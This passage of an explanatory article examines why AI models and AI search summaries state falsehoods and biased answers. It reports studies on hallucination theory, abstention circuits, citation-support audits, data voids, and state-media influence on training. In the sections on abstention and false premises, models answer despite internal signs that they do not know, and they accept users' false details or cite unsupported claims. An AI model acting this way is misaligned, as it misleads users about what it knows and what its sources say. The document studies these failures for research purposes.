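To test the idea, researchers trained models on data with different shares of facts that appeared only once. The models then proposed chemical formulas with specified properties, or changes to DNA sequences, and the researchers checked these against results from after the models were trained. Models trained on a larger share of once-only facts consistently made more correct predictions. A model that never went beyond its training text would stop inventing birthdays, but it would also miss these correct predictions.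 This objection does not affect the general bound, which holds however guessable the missing facts are.

Das and Srivastava identify a different weakness in Kalai and Vempala's result. In one form of the result, the guaranteed hallucination rate shrinks as the training text grows, so enough text might solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala ruled this out by adding an assumption. Das and Srivastava conclude without that assumption that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that keeps producing unseen statements. But they still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the objection about discoveries applies to their result as well.

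In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) explain how a language model could state false things even if its training text contained every relevant fact and no errors. They assume the model has too little memory to store all the facts exactly. They prove that, under the usual measure of prediction error, its best strategy is to be confident about every true fact and equally confident about some false ones, rather than to forget some facts and become unsure of others.

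A language model with limited memory is like a doorman who can remember only the guests' initials. He lets in every guest, but also any stranger whose initials match, because he cannot tell them apart. A model that accepts every true fact needs one more bit of memory per fact each time it halves the share of falsehoods it accepts. Even a small share can do damage because there are so many falsehoods. If a model accepted 1% of wrong birthdays, it would accept between three and four wrong dates per person on average.

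Guo and Li saw this pattern in small models that they trained on random strings, and in larger ones that they trained further on the identification numbers of real books. Commercial models have far more capacity, but not all of it is available for trivia. They also use it to store the regularities of language and reasoning, which improve prediction more than an obscure date does.

This account also explains why letting a model decline to answer is not enough to prevent false statements. If the model gives some falsehoods the same confidence as facts, no confidence threshold can separate the two. Raising the threshold makes the model refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

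Some false statements occur because a model fails to use knowledge it has, not because of missing facts or limited memory. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes cases in which models take a shortcut to a wrong conclusion, although separate tests show that they have the relevant facts. More memorization would not obviously help in these cases.

### What changes when the model can look things up

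The bound also applies to models with web search, but search can make it much lower. If the retrieved text includes an obituary with the right birthday, the model only has to copy the date, which training can teach it to do. The model should then be good at telling the right date from the wrong ones, so the bound falls toward zero. Guo and Li's memory limit also matters less, because the date is on the page. Both theories therefore fit the earlier comparison of Gemini 3 with and without search, in which searching seemed to remove most of the errors.

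But a lower bound of zero does not guarantee zero errors, since the system may still miss or misuse the right page. Some birthdays are not on any page, and when a search doesn't find the answer, the assistant can avoid a false statement only by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also note that search may not help with mistakes like miscounting letters.

### Can a model tell that it doesn't know?

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that the answer is missing, and that sign has to influence what it writes. The evidence suggests that models often have this sign but write an answer anyway.

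Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models just before they produced the first word of an answer. They compared each model's strongest tendency to begin a normal answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know". Some questions had no definite answer, while others came with passages that lacked the necessary information, as can happen when a search returns the wrong pages.

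Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this comparison ranked them correctly about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. This figure ranged from 11% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 41% for one of Google's Gemma models.

The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components that promote answering act early, and their effect accumulates. Those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse it. Strengthening the answering components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining components a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers.

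A small program that read the signals from these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, so the models contained useful information that they did not use. The ten models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), compared with about 600 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The program also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, but it is not known whether the largest commercial models have the same weakness.

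Telling a model to abstain can work surprisingly well. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no supporting evidence. By default, the models answered every question. When the instructions told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo did so 62 times. The test counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it measured whether the models followed the instruction more than whether they could recognize what they didn't know. On ten other questions that came with enough evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined to answer one.

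The probabilities that a model gives to its own words are a less dependable guide to whether its answer is true. *CrossHallu* (2026) compared these probabilities for false and correct answers in six models. On a standard set of questions, they overlapped considerably in most of the models and were clearly separate only in Aya. The difference was larger on adversarial and culturally specific questions. A model can evidently give a false answer probabilities as high as those of a true one, as Guo and Li's theory predicts for at least some falsehoods.

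Larger models also give false answers. For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. The instructions set the credit for abstaining so that a model should answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, or 90% in another round. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold.

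A cruder check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of correct answers. The researchers had each model answer a question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and treated any disagreement as an abstention. This would probably have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai, but it cannot catch a wrong date that a model gives every time.

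## Why do errors remain when the assistant reads web pages?

Web search makes assistants much more accurate. On the North American questions in Suzgun and colleagues' news test, chatbots picked the right answer from five options 89–97% of the time with search on, but only 51–61% of the time with it off. Even with search on, 1,497 of their 12,600 answers across all six regions were wrong.

The researchers had three language models sort these errors by cause and went with the majority.

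| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the same topic with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The chatbot had the right information but submitted a malformed answer | 137 | 9.2% |
| The chatbot's own reasoning or prior beliefs replaced the evidence | 123 | 8.2% |
| The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 67 | 4.5% |
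| The chatbot misread the right page | 49 | 3.3% |
| The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The chatbot dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

More than 70% of the errors therefore arose before the chatbot had a suitable page to read. These shares are approximate because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The accuracy scores imply that GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, made more than 40% of the errors.

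The malformed answers result mostly from the test itself. On a question about India's intelligence service, GPT-5 submitted the letter for the wrong ministry, then correctly explained that the service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat. A few answers marked wrong may not be errors. The BBC reported that *Dawson's Creek* had averaged about six million viewers, but Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from the season figures on Wikipedia and received no credit.

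### Searching for the wrong thing

An assistant can make an error as soon as it turns the question into a search. Outsiders rarely see these searches, so the evidence is mostly indirect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers felt that the chatbots treated the words of a question as loose keywords and missed what the user meant. When one prompt described an event that never took place, a chatbot supported the false description with information about something similar.

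An assistant that searches the web can also repeat a mistake in the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in questions about real news. One article had reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The researchers altered the question to ask for the Heritage Foundation's figure. A search on the topic turns up the 53%, and a chatbot that doesn't check whose figure it is credits the wrong organization.

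Four chatbots that had answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly succeeded on only 19–70% of questions altered to include a false detail. An answer counted as a success if it rejected the false detail or recovered the real facts. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time.

The researchers attribute the errors to chatbots searching for material that fits the user's version of events. That can't fully explain them, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. The test had only 100 questions per chatbot, all in English and all designed to mislead, so it doesn't show how often users' ordinary mistakes lead to wrong answers.

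### Missing pages and near misses

A sensible search still fails if it can't reach the information. *Programming Prescience* (2026) quotes builders of forecasting bots, which use language models to predict events. One builder said a lot of data sits in interactive dashboards. The figures appear only after the page has loaded and often have no web address of their own, so search tools tend not to index them. Other builders ran into restricted access.

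Some publishers keep AI companies off their sites. The BBC, for example, restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action over it. Suzgun and colleagues wrote all their questions from BBC reports, yet Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of its answers, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4. An assistant can still answer correctly from other sites, as Claude did for 90% of the questions.

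When no page has the answer, the model may infer one from related facts. Chatbots were asked when a town councillor in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. Gemini 3 Pro found that the lockdown began around 13:20 and that people left the school "more than two hours" later, so it answered 15:30, with four citations. That is a reasonable estimate of when people left the school, but the councillor heard nothing until after 17:00.

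Pages that nearly match the question cause almost as many errors as missing ones. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language pages put the share at 10–12%. A chatbot that got the question in Hindi found the English figure and gave that. (The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages.)

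When asked how much the United States had collected in tariffs the previous year, Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion, but the BBC's figure was $240 billion. Gemini had found one report that counted excise duties as well as customs duties, and another that gave an annualized rate. The researchers call such answers "smart wrong" because they match the page the assistant read but don't answer the question it was asked.

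The pages an assistant finds also vary from day to day. Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews for the same query on different dates, and only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same pages. On average, the two Overviews in each pair shared about 16% of the pages that either one cited. These were trending queries, so the news had often changed between dates, but the result helps explain why an assistant can be right one day and wrong the next.

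### Misread pages and merged facts

A model usually finds the fact once the right page is in its input, but not always. The BBC reported that the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry* cost less than C$5 million per episode, or US$3.6 million. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the correct C$5 million figure, and also an article in the *Harvard Independent* that put the budget at about "$3.6 million". It mistook the second figure for Canadian dollars and answered C$3.6 million, explaining that this was the most specific figure.

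The model also has to match each fact to the right person, company or year. The Overview that named Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia had evidently mixed up two places with the same name.

Assistants can also merge separate events. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a question about a $5 billion investment that no company had made. Several companies had made similar investments in other years or in different amounts, and these tended to cause errors in both chatbots and AI search summaries. Merging two people can do more harm because it can attribute one person's crimes to another, and courts have already ruled on such cases.

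### Memory against the page

What the model learned in training sometimes conflicts with what it has just read. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, 8.2% of the errors came from a chatbot putting its own reasoning or prior beliefs ahead of the retrieved evidence. For example, a BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. A different answer option matched the standard figure of 4,096 kilometers (about 2,545 miles), and choosing that option counted as an error.

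A chatbot that overrides its sources can still be accurate overall. Overriding sources accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, against 6–10% for the other chatbots, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of all questions correctly. The researchers think this tendency supports its accuracy, though it also makes its mistakes harder to predict. A model has to reject some pages, such as the satirical advice about eating rocks, and accept others that correct its memory, such as reports that Ricky Hatton had died.

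### Links to the wrong page

Early assistants very often cited pages that did not support their answers. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports an audit by Nelson Liu and colleagues, in which crowd workers judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. About half of the statements lacked full support from their citations, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the statement they accompanied. The assistants did fairly well when they could copy from one page but struggled when they had to combine information from several.

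Medical answers had the same problem. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, tested whether the sources that language models cited for medical statements supported them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in this audit, a working link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models that retrieved documents.

Later papers quote SourceCheckup's results differently. Xu and colleagues report that 50–90% of statements were not fully supported, while Suzgun and colleagues report 30–50%. The higher range probably describes whole answers, which fail if any one statement is not fully supported. SourceCheckup tested older models, so neither range is a good guide to current ones.

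Citing sources more often does not make a chatbot more accurate. In the news test, GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% of them right. Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues checked on a much larger scale whether cited pages support what the assistant writes. They collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026 and could check 7,491. Of the others, 80 contained no checkable claims and 12 cited only social media.

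A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, first split each Overview into separate factual claims, about 13 on average, and reworded them so that each made sense on its own. It then compared every claim with the full text of the pages that the Overview cited. It found support for 89.0% of the 98,020 claims, although for 4.4% the support was only in broader terms. The other 11.0% failed in three ways:

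- No cited page mentioned the claim (7.0%).
- A cited page contradicted the claim (2.7%).
- The cited pages disagreed with each other about the claim (1.4%).

In 41.9% of the Overviews, every claim was supported, so most Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. In 2.7% of them, more than half of the claims were unsupported.

One of the claims contradicted by a cited page was that Artemis II orbits the Moon. The search had found a relevant page, which explicitly ruled out an orbit. The label doesn't show whether the model misread the page or fell back on what it had learned about other Moon missions.

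Because a language model did the checking, the researchers had two people test its work. The model had extracted 1,379 claims from 100 Overviews. Only 24 of these were faulty, but it had missed 273 other facts, or about one in six. The two people also reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favorable to the Overview.

All 60 verdicts that counted against an Overview held up. That is reassuring, but 20 verdicts per label is a small sample. If the model were wrong about one label 10% of the time, it would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of getting all 20 right.

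A bigger problem is that the researchers did not read posts on social media and video sites, such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, which often block automated visitors. Some claims that looked unsupported may have come from those posts. About 60% of the claims that no page mentioned or that a page contradicted were in Overviews that cited at least one of these sites. If the unread posts supported all those claims, the failure rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

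The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is too generous. If a cited page contradicts a claim, a Reddit post that supports the claim only shows that the sources disagree, and the claim still counts as a failure. Excusing only the claims that no page mentioned would leave a failure rate of about 6.7%.

Timing also made some Overviews look worse than they were. The cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, mainly because people were asking about the weather. Google gave live figures, and the pages had changed by the time the researchers copied them.

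Google told NPR that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages, and that they can go beyond the question because the system runs related searches. Drawing on several pages does not explain the failures, because the checking model read all the cited pages it could get. The related searches might explain them if Google uses pages it does not cite, but then readers have no way to check those claims either.

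The test was also lenient in that a claim passed if any part of any cited page supported it, even if the link beside the claim led somewhere else. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that the citations pointed to, which may partly explain why it found about three times as many unsupported claims.

### False pages and scarce ones

A claim can pass this kind of test and still be false, because the page itself may be wrong. In 2026, ProPublica reporters were investigating John Calce, a Texas businessman who had struggled for years to fund an oil refinery. Shortly before publication, they looked up another company he had registered, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website described more than 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world, with room for 28 million barrels of oil.

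Google's AI Overview appeared to confirm this. When a reporter searched for an award that the website mentioned, the Overview listed the company among the award's "recent notable recipients".

The company is legally registered, but almost everything on its website seems to be made up. The reporters found no trace of the company's executives. Its phone numbers did not work, and the Texas numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code contained a leftover message from an AI tool, and its registration led to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Hostinger took the site down after the reporters asked about it. A lawyer for Calce's refinery company denied any connection with the site, and ProPublica never found out who had made it or why.

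Google replied that for uncommon search terms like these, there may be no high-quality information. Researchers call such gaps data voids. Few people had written about Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, so a fake website had little competition.

Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to a working paper reported by NPR. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the heavily covered massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, all except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia, according to Lawfare.

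Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested whether a scarcity of reliable information or deliberate manipulation better explains why chatbots cite Russian propaganda. In April 2025 they gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites. They repeated the prompts from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

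Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers therefore blame this lack of coverage rather than a successful campaign to feed propaganda to chatbots.

But a propagandist can exploit a scarcity of pages or deliberately create a data void, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who invents a story about an obscure laboratory will at first have written the only pages about that story. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) raises this concern about a referendum in Iceland. Trustworthy pages in Icelandic were thin or absent for many of the study's questions, so anyone who flooded the web with Icelandic text might get an assistant to cite it.

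AI has made this kind of text very easy to produce, and assistants already cite a good deal of it. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

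This is not an error rate, because Pangram can misjudge a page and an AI-written page can be accurate. But AI-written pages may contain claims made up by the model that wrote them, which the assistant then repeats with a citation. Allaham and Diakopoulos also point to evidence that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than sites that carry misinformation do, which would leave assistants with a worse selection of pages.

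### Why better sources are not enough

If assistants stopped using false pages, they would repeat fewer falsehoods but still make claims that their sources do not support, as the Artemis II answer did. Overviews already cite more credible sites, on average, than the full first page of ordinary results, yet their sources still do not support about one claim in nine.

Xu and colleagues describe source quality and claim support as "largely independent", though they don't quantify the relationship. Their results by topic suggest the two may be loosely connected. Shopping Overviews cited less credible sites than health Overviews did, and fewer of their claims had support. But science Overviews cited the most credible sites of any topic, and 8% of their claims still lacked support.

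Medical systems have the same limitation. Having a model draw on authoritative documents can improve its answers, but according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, the answers can still contain statements that contradict established medical knowledge.

Better retrieval would prevent many errors in the news test, where Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots almost always gave the right answer once they had the right source. But the 289 errors that came from misreading, mixing up or overriding the evidence could have remained even if the search had always found the right page.

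Suzgun and colleagues also graded one fact per question, while Xu and colleagues checked about 13 claims per Overview. An assistant can copy the fact the user asked for and then add others that are not on any page it cites. One Overview stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. That may well be true, but the cited pages mentioned only other sellers. Because a model writes likely continuations, it can easily name a familiar ticket seller in a paragraph about festival tickets, even when its sources are good.

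## How does bias make answers misleading?

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a Google search for "beneficial effects of nicotine". The AI answer listed improved mood, improved concentration, reduced appetite and reduced muscle tension. Every item could be true and be supported by a reliable page, so the answer might pass the checks that Xu and colleagues ran. But someone who read only this list would not learn that nicotine is addictive.

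The searcher asked for benefits, so Google answered the question as worded. The list misleads a reader who uses it to decide whether to start vaping. But one such list doesn't establish bias. If a search for nicotine's harms returns an equally one-sided list, the assistant is following the wording of the question, as with the two iguana questions, rather than favoring nicotine.

Bias can enter at four points: the text a model is trained on, the pages a search selects, the facts and wording the model chooses, and the company's decision to show an AI answer at all.

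### When is a lean an error?

Bias in an answer is an error when it leaves readers believing something the evidence contradicts. This can happen when an answer gives a fringe theory as much space as a well-tested one.

Fact-checking often cannot determine which side of a debate an answer should present first or how much space each side deserves. An answer about rent control could open with tenants who kept their homes or with landlords who stopped building, and an editor could defend either choice.

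Researchers usually get around this by comparing answers with a baseline, such as ordinary search results, which have their own biases, or answers to the same question in English. A comparison can show that the two sets differ consistently, but not which is closer to the truth.

### The text a model learns from

Governments that control the press supply a good deal of the text language models learn from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces how this happens with Chinese state media.

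Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long stretches of wording that also appeared in about 730,000 news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of this text in place.

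Companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed 3–10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases common on the Chinese web, which suggests that they had seen such state articles in training.

To test whether this text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did general Chinese web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000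 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

The researchers then put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared the paired answers, without knowing which was which, and picked the one more favorable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

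Even with a lean this strong, about one comparison in four went the other way, so a user who tried a single question could easily miss it. A user could also see a lean where there is none. If a model had no lean, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and there would still be about a 17% chance that the Chinese answer looked more favorable in at least seven of ten comparisons. The chance that it did so in at least 75 of 100 independent comparisons would be less than one in a million.

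The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to answer more favorably about the government in the country's own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers differed little between languages or were slightly more favorable in English. *Cross-National Audit*, an online update, found the same overall pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The update excludes questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed about a third of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

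The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. People under strict governments may write more warmly about those governments for several reasons, including fear and censorship, and models would learn from that text too. The Llama experiment is better evidence of a cause, but Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have affected it more than they would affect a commercial model.

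The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

### Whose pages the assistant uses

An assistant that searches the web could correct a bias from training, but only if the pages it finds are less biased. The language of the question also affects which sources it cites. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined citations of countries' own news outlets in AI answers. State-controlled media received 16.7% of these citations when the question was in the national language, and 6.0% when it was in English.

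In the national language, assistants cited state-controlled outlets about as often as the outlets' share of news traffic would predict, so they don't necessarily seek out state media. But they cited comparable commercial outlets only 61% as often as those outlets' traffic would predict. Paywalls may be part of the reason, since Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often don't have them.

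Assistants can also favor foreign coverage of a country's affairs. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested three search engines and four language models with web search on questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries. In simulated searches by local people in their own language, only 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The language models' shares were lower, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 11.6 for Perplexity's Sonar.

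The smaller gap is indistinguishable from noise if Google alone is the baseline. Results for tourists and people searching from the United States varied by model. All four models are now old.

Whether this regional lean is a fault depends on the story. A foreign news agency may report a strike in Lima accurately but leave out what a Peruvian reader most wants to know. Using more domestic sources would not always help, because in a country where the government controls the press, it could mean using more state media.

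Researchers have found related biases in language models without search. Kerche and colleagues describe an experiment in which two older models suggested jobs for people who had been laid off in the United States, and recommended lower-paying ones to Mexicans. Researchers have also tested models for gender bias in hiring, but there is little comparable evidence for AI search.

### Are the sources less credible than ordinary search results?

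Two large studies of AI Overviews have seemingly opposite results. Aral and colleagues ran about 12,000 queries in seven countries in 2024 and repeated them in 2025, eventually in 243 countries, collecting 2.8 million AI and ordinary search results in all. The Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. They also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones.

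The ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets for reliability and political slant. It rates only about a fifth of the domains in the study, so the comparison leaves out the rest. The researchers also merged its medium and low credibility tiers, so a site with patchy sourcing counts the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories. A finding of "more low-credibility sources" might therefore mean mostly mediocre ones.

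The political result is also easy to overinterpret. The researchers counted sites that the service labels "pro-science" as centrist, and combined "left-center" with "left". If an Overview cites a science site where ordinary search lists a left-center newspaper, this counts as a shift away from the left. The ratings also apply to whole outlets rather than individual pages, so a page cited from a right-leaning newspaper may only report a football score.

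In a sample of trending US queries, Xu and colleagues found that the domains cited in Overviews were more credible on average than those on the full first page of ordinary results. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters gets 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Overview sources averaged 0.732 and first-page links 0.611.

But a first page in this study had about 32 links on average, and half of all the links went to social media, video and forum sites, compared with 14% of Overview citations. Many people stop at the third result, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the links near the top.

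| Ordinary links counted | Overview sources | Ordinary links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Full first page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

(The Overview scores change slightly because each row includes only queries with a rated link on both sides.)

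Overviews do better than the full page largely because the lower part of the page is weak. They do slightly worse than the links people are most likely to open. Few readers would notice even the biggest deficit, 0.037, which is about a quarter of the gap between Reuters and the *New York Times*.

The choice of rating scheme does not resolve the disagreement. When Xu and colleagues switched to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual reporting, Overviews still scored higher than the full page. The lead was much smaller under a scheme by Lasser and colleagues, and there was no significant difference under another scheme, which infers a news site's reliability from its links with other sites.

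Which sites have a rating matters more. The original score favored Overviews by 0.133 on sites that Media Bias/Fact Check also covers, but by only 0.008 on sites in the Lasser list and 0.005 on sites in the link-based list. Each study therefore describes only the sites its raters covered. The original score covers 60% of Overview citations but only 49% of first-page links.

The studies also used different queries, in different countries and at different times. Aral and colleagues drew most of their queries from public collections of older searches and finished in November 2025, while Xu and colleagues began in March 2026. Google may have changed how it selects sources in between. Together, the results do not show that Overviews rely on sources much worse than the first few links.

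Aral and colleagues have firmer evidence on variety. They found that Overviews were less varied than the excerpts on the ordinary results page in every category of query. To measure variety, they converted each sentence or bullet point of an Overview into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between the lists. They did the same for the excerpts.

One writer's sentences resemble each other more than ten writers' excerpts do, so the researchers tested whether style explained the gap in variety. They had a model paraphrase a quarter of the sample so that everything was in a similar style, and the gap grew. But low variety is a fault only if there is something to disagree about, and a question about the boiling point of water needs only one answer.

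Overviews also linked more often to the 1,000 most popular websites and less often to obscure ones. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews spread their links more widely than ordinary results. The five most-cited sites received 20% of citations, compared with 47% of first-page links. Both findings can be true because an assistant can spread its links over many popular sites.

### What the answer keeps and how it words it

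An AI answer can cite pages that contributed little to it, so a reader who sees eight links may wrongly assume that the answer draws on all eight. To measure how much each page contributed, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, split AI answers into single factual statements and had a language model judge how far each cited page supported them. A page that supports few of the statements has contributed little to the answer.

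In AI Overviews, support from social media and forum pages was 22.1 percentage points below the average for pages cited in the same answer. Pages with a negative tone were 13.8 points below average, while Wikipedia was 5.4 points above. If the pattern for negative pages holds for product reviews, an Overview could link to a damning review and repeat little of it. A version of GPT-4o mini with web search showed no significant bias against negative pages, so not all AI search tools share this bias.

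The researchers caution that a page with little influence may not have deserved more. A forum thread, for instance, may only repeat what an encyclopedia explains better. The researchers also did not measure political slant.

Huang and colleagues also counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words when GPT-4o mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. The share of words expressing certainty fell less steeply, so the answers based on search sounded more assertive overall.

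The researchers conclude that the answers are more confident than their sources warrant. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because they compared the answers with those of a model without search, not with the wording of the pages. A model that has just found the answer on a page has less reason to say "perhaps". The larger drop is also between two companies' models, which may have different styles.

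Leaving out a warning can do more harm than leaving out a hedge such as "perhaps". *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) covers questions about baby care and pregnancy. According to Huang and colleagues, the audit found that Overviews and featured snippets, the excerpts that Google displays above other results, disagreed with each other on 33% of the queries. Both rarely included medical safeguards. An accurate sentence about a remedy can mislead a parent if it doesn't say when to call a doctor.

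Commercial bias can also enter at this step, when a model chooses which products to recommend. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), which tested three commercial models, reports that well-known brands completely dominated the recommendations when the products looked identical, but lost this advantage as soon as the models had any information about quality. Most shopping pages carry ratings or specifications, so fame alone may matter less in practice.

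Sellers can influence the choice more cheaply by changing their wording. Marketing language that cited an authority's endorsement was enough to overcome the famous brands' advantage, and it had the same effect as a real improvement of 0.17 rating points. When all but a few brands used this language, those few received no recommendations. An assistant that reads sellers' pages could therefore favor whoever makes the grandest claims, without saying anything false itself.

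### Conspiracy theories and false balance

Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam of ADM+S, an Australian research center that studies automated decision-making, examined a bias that is closer to plain error. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), they collected Google results on two topics for a week in January 2026. One was chemtrails, the belief that aircraft trails are part of secret programs to alter the weather. The other was 15-minute cities, an urban planning idea that some people believe is an elite plot to monitor and control residents.

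They compared neutral searches with ones a believer might make, such as "15 minute city segregation". The wording changed the Overviews noticeably, especially for less familiar stories. Most Overviews for believers' searches rejected the conspiracy theory, but often just called it misinformation, without giving the facts or arguments that might persuade someone.

Of the Overviews on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The older chemtrails theory caused far fewer problems. Researchers had criticized Google in 2015 for giving that theory visibility, and the company had demoted problematic results. There has been less time to publish rebuttals of the newer theory, which may also help explain the difference.

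One of the Overviews they criticize compared 15-minute cities with "smart cities", which use connected technology to manage services. It added that "the control aspect is where critics focus their backlash". That sentence is true, and people who reject the conspiracy theory may still worry about surveillance in smart cities. But the quoted passage doesn't state that the alleged plot does not exist. A stricter or more lenient reader could count such cases differently, so the 12.5% depends partly on judgment.

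Ordinary search results for believers' queries also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Google replied that Overviews, like traditional search, are meant to match web content to the words in the query. That matching is the problem, because a person who searches with a conspiracy theorist's vocabulary is more likely to get material that uses it.

### Whether an AI answer appears at all

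Google also shapes what people read by showing an Overview for some searches and withholding it for others. If it withholds them unevenly, it may make some subjects easier to learn about than others, even though withholding an Overview adds no false statement and users still get links.

Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at ADM+S, analyzed more than 17,000 Google results on politics and news in Australia between April and June 2025. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), nearly half of the searches produced an Overview. Searches about political issues tended to get longer, more structured summaries than searches about political news.

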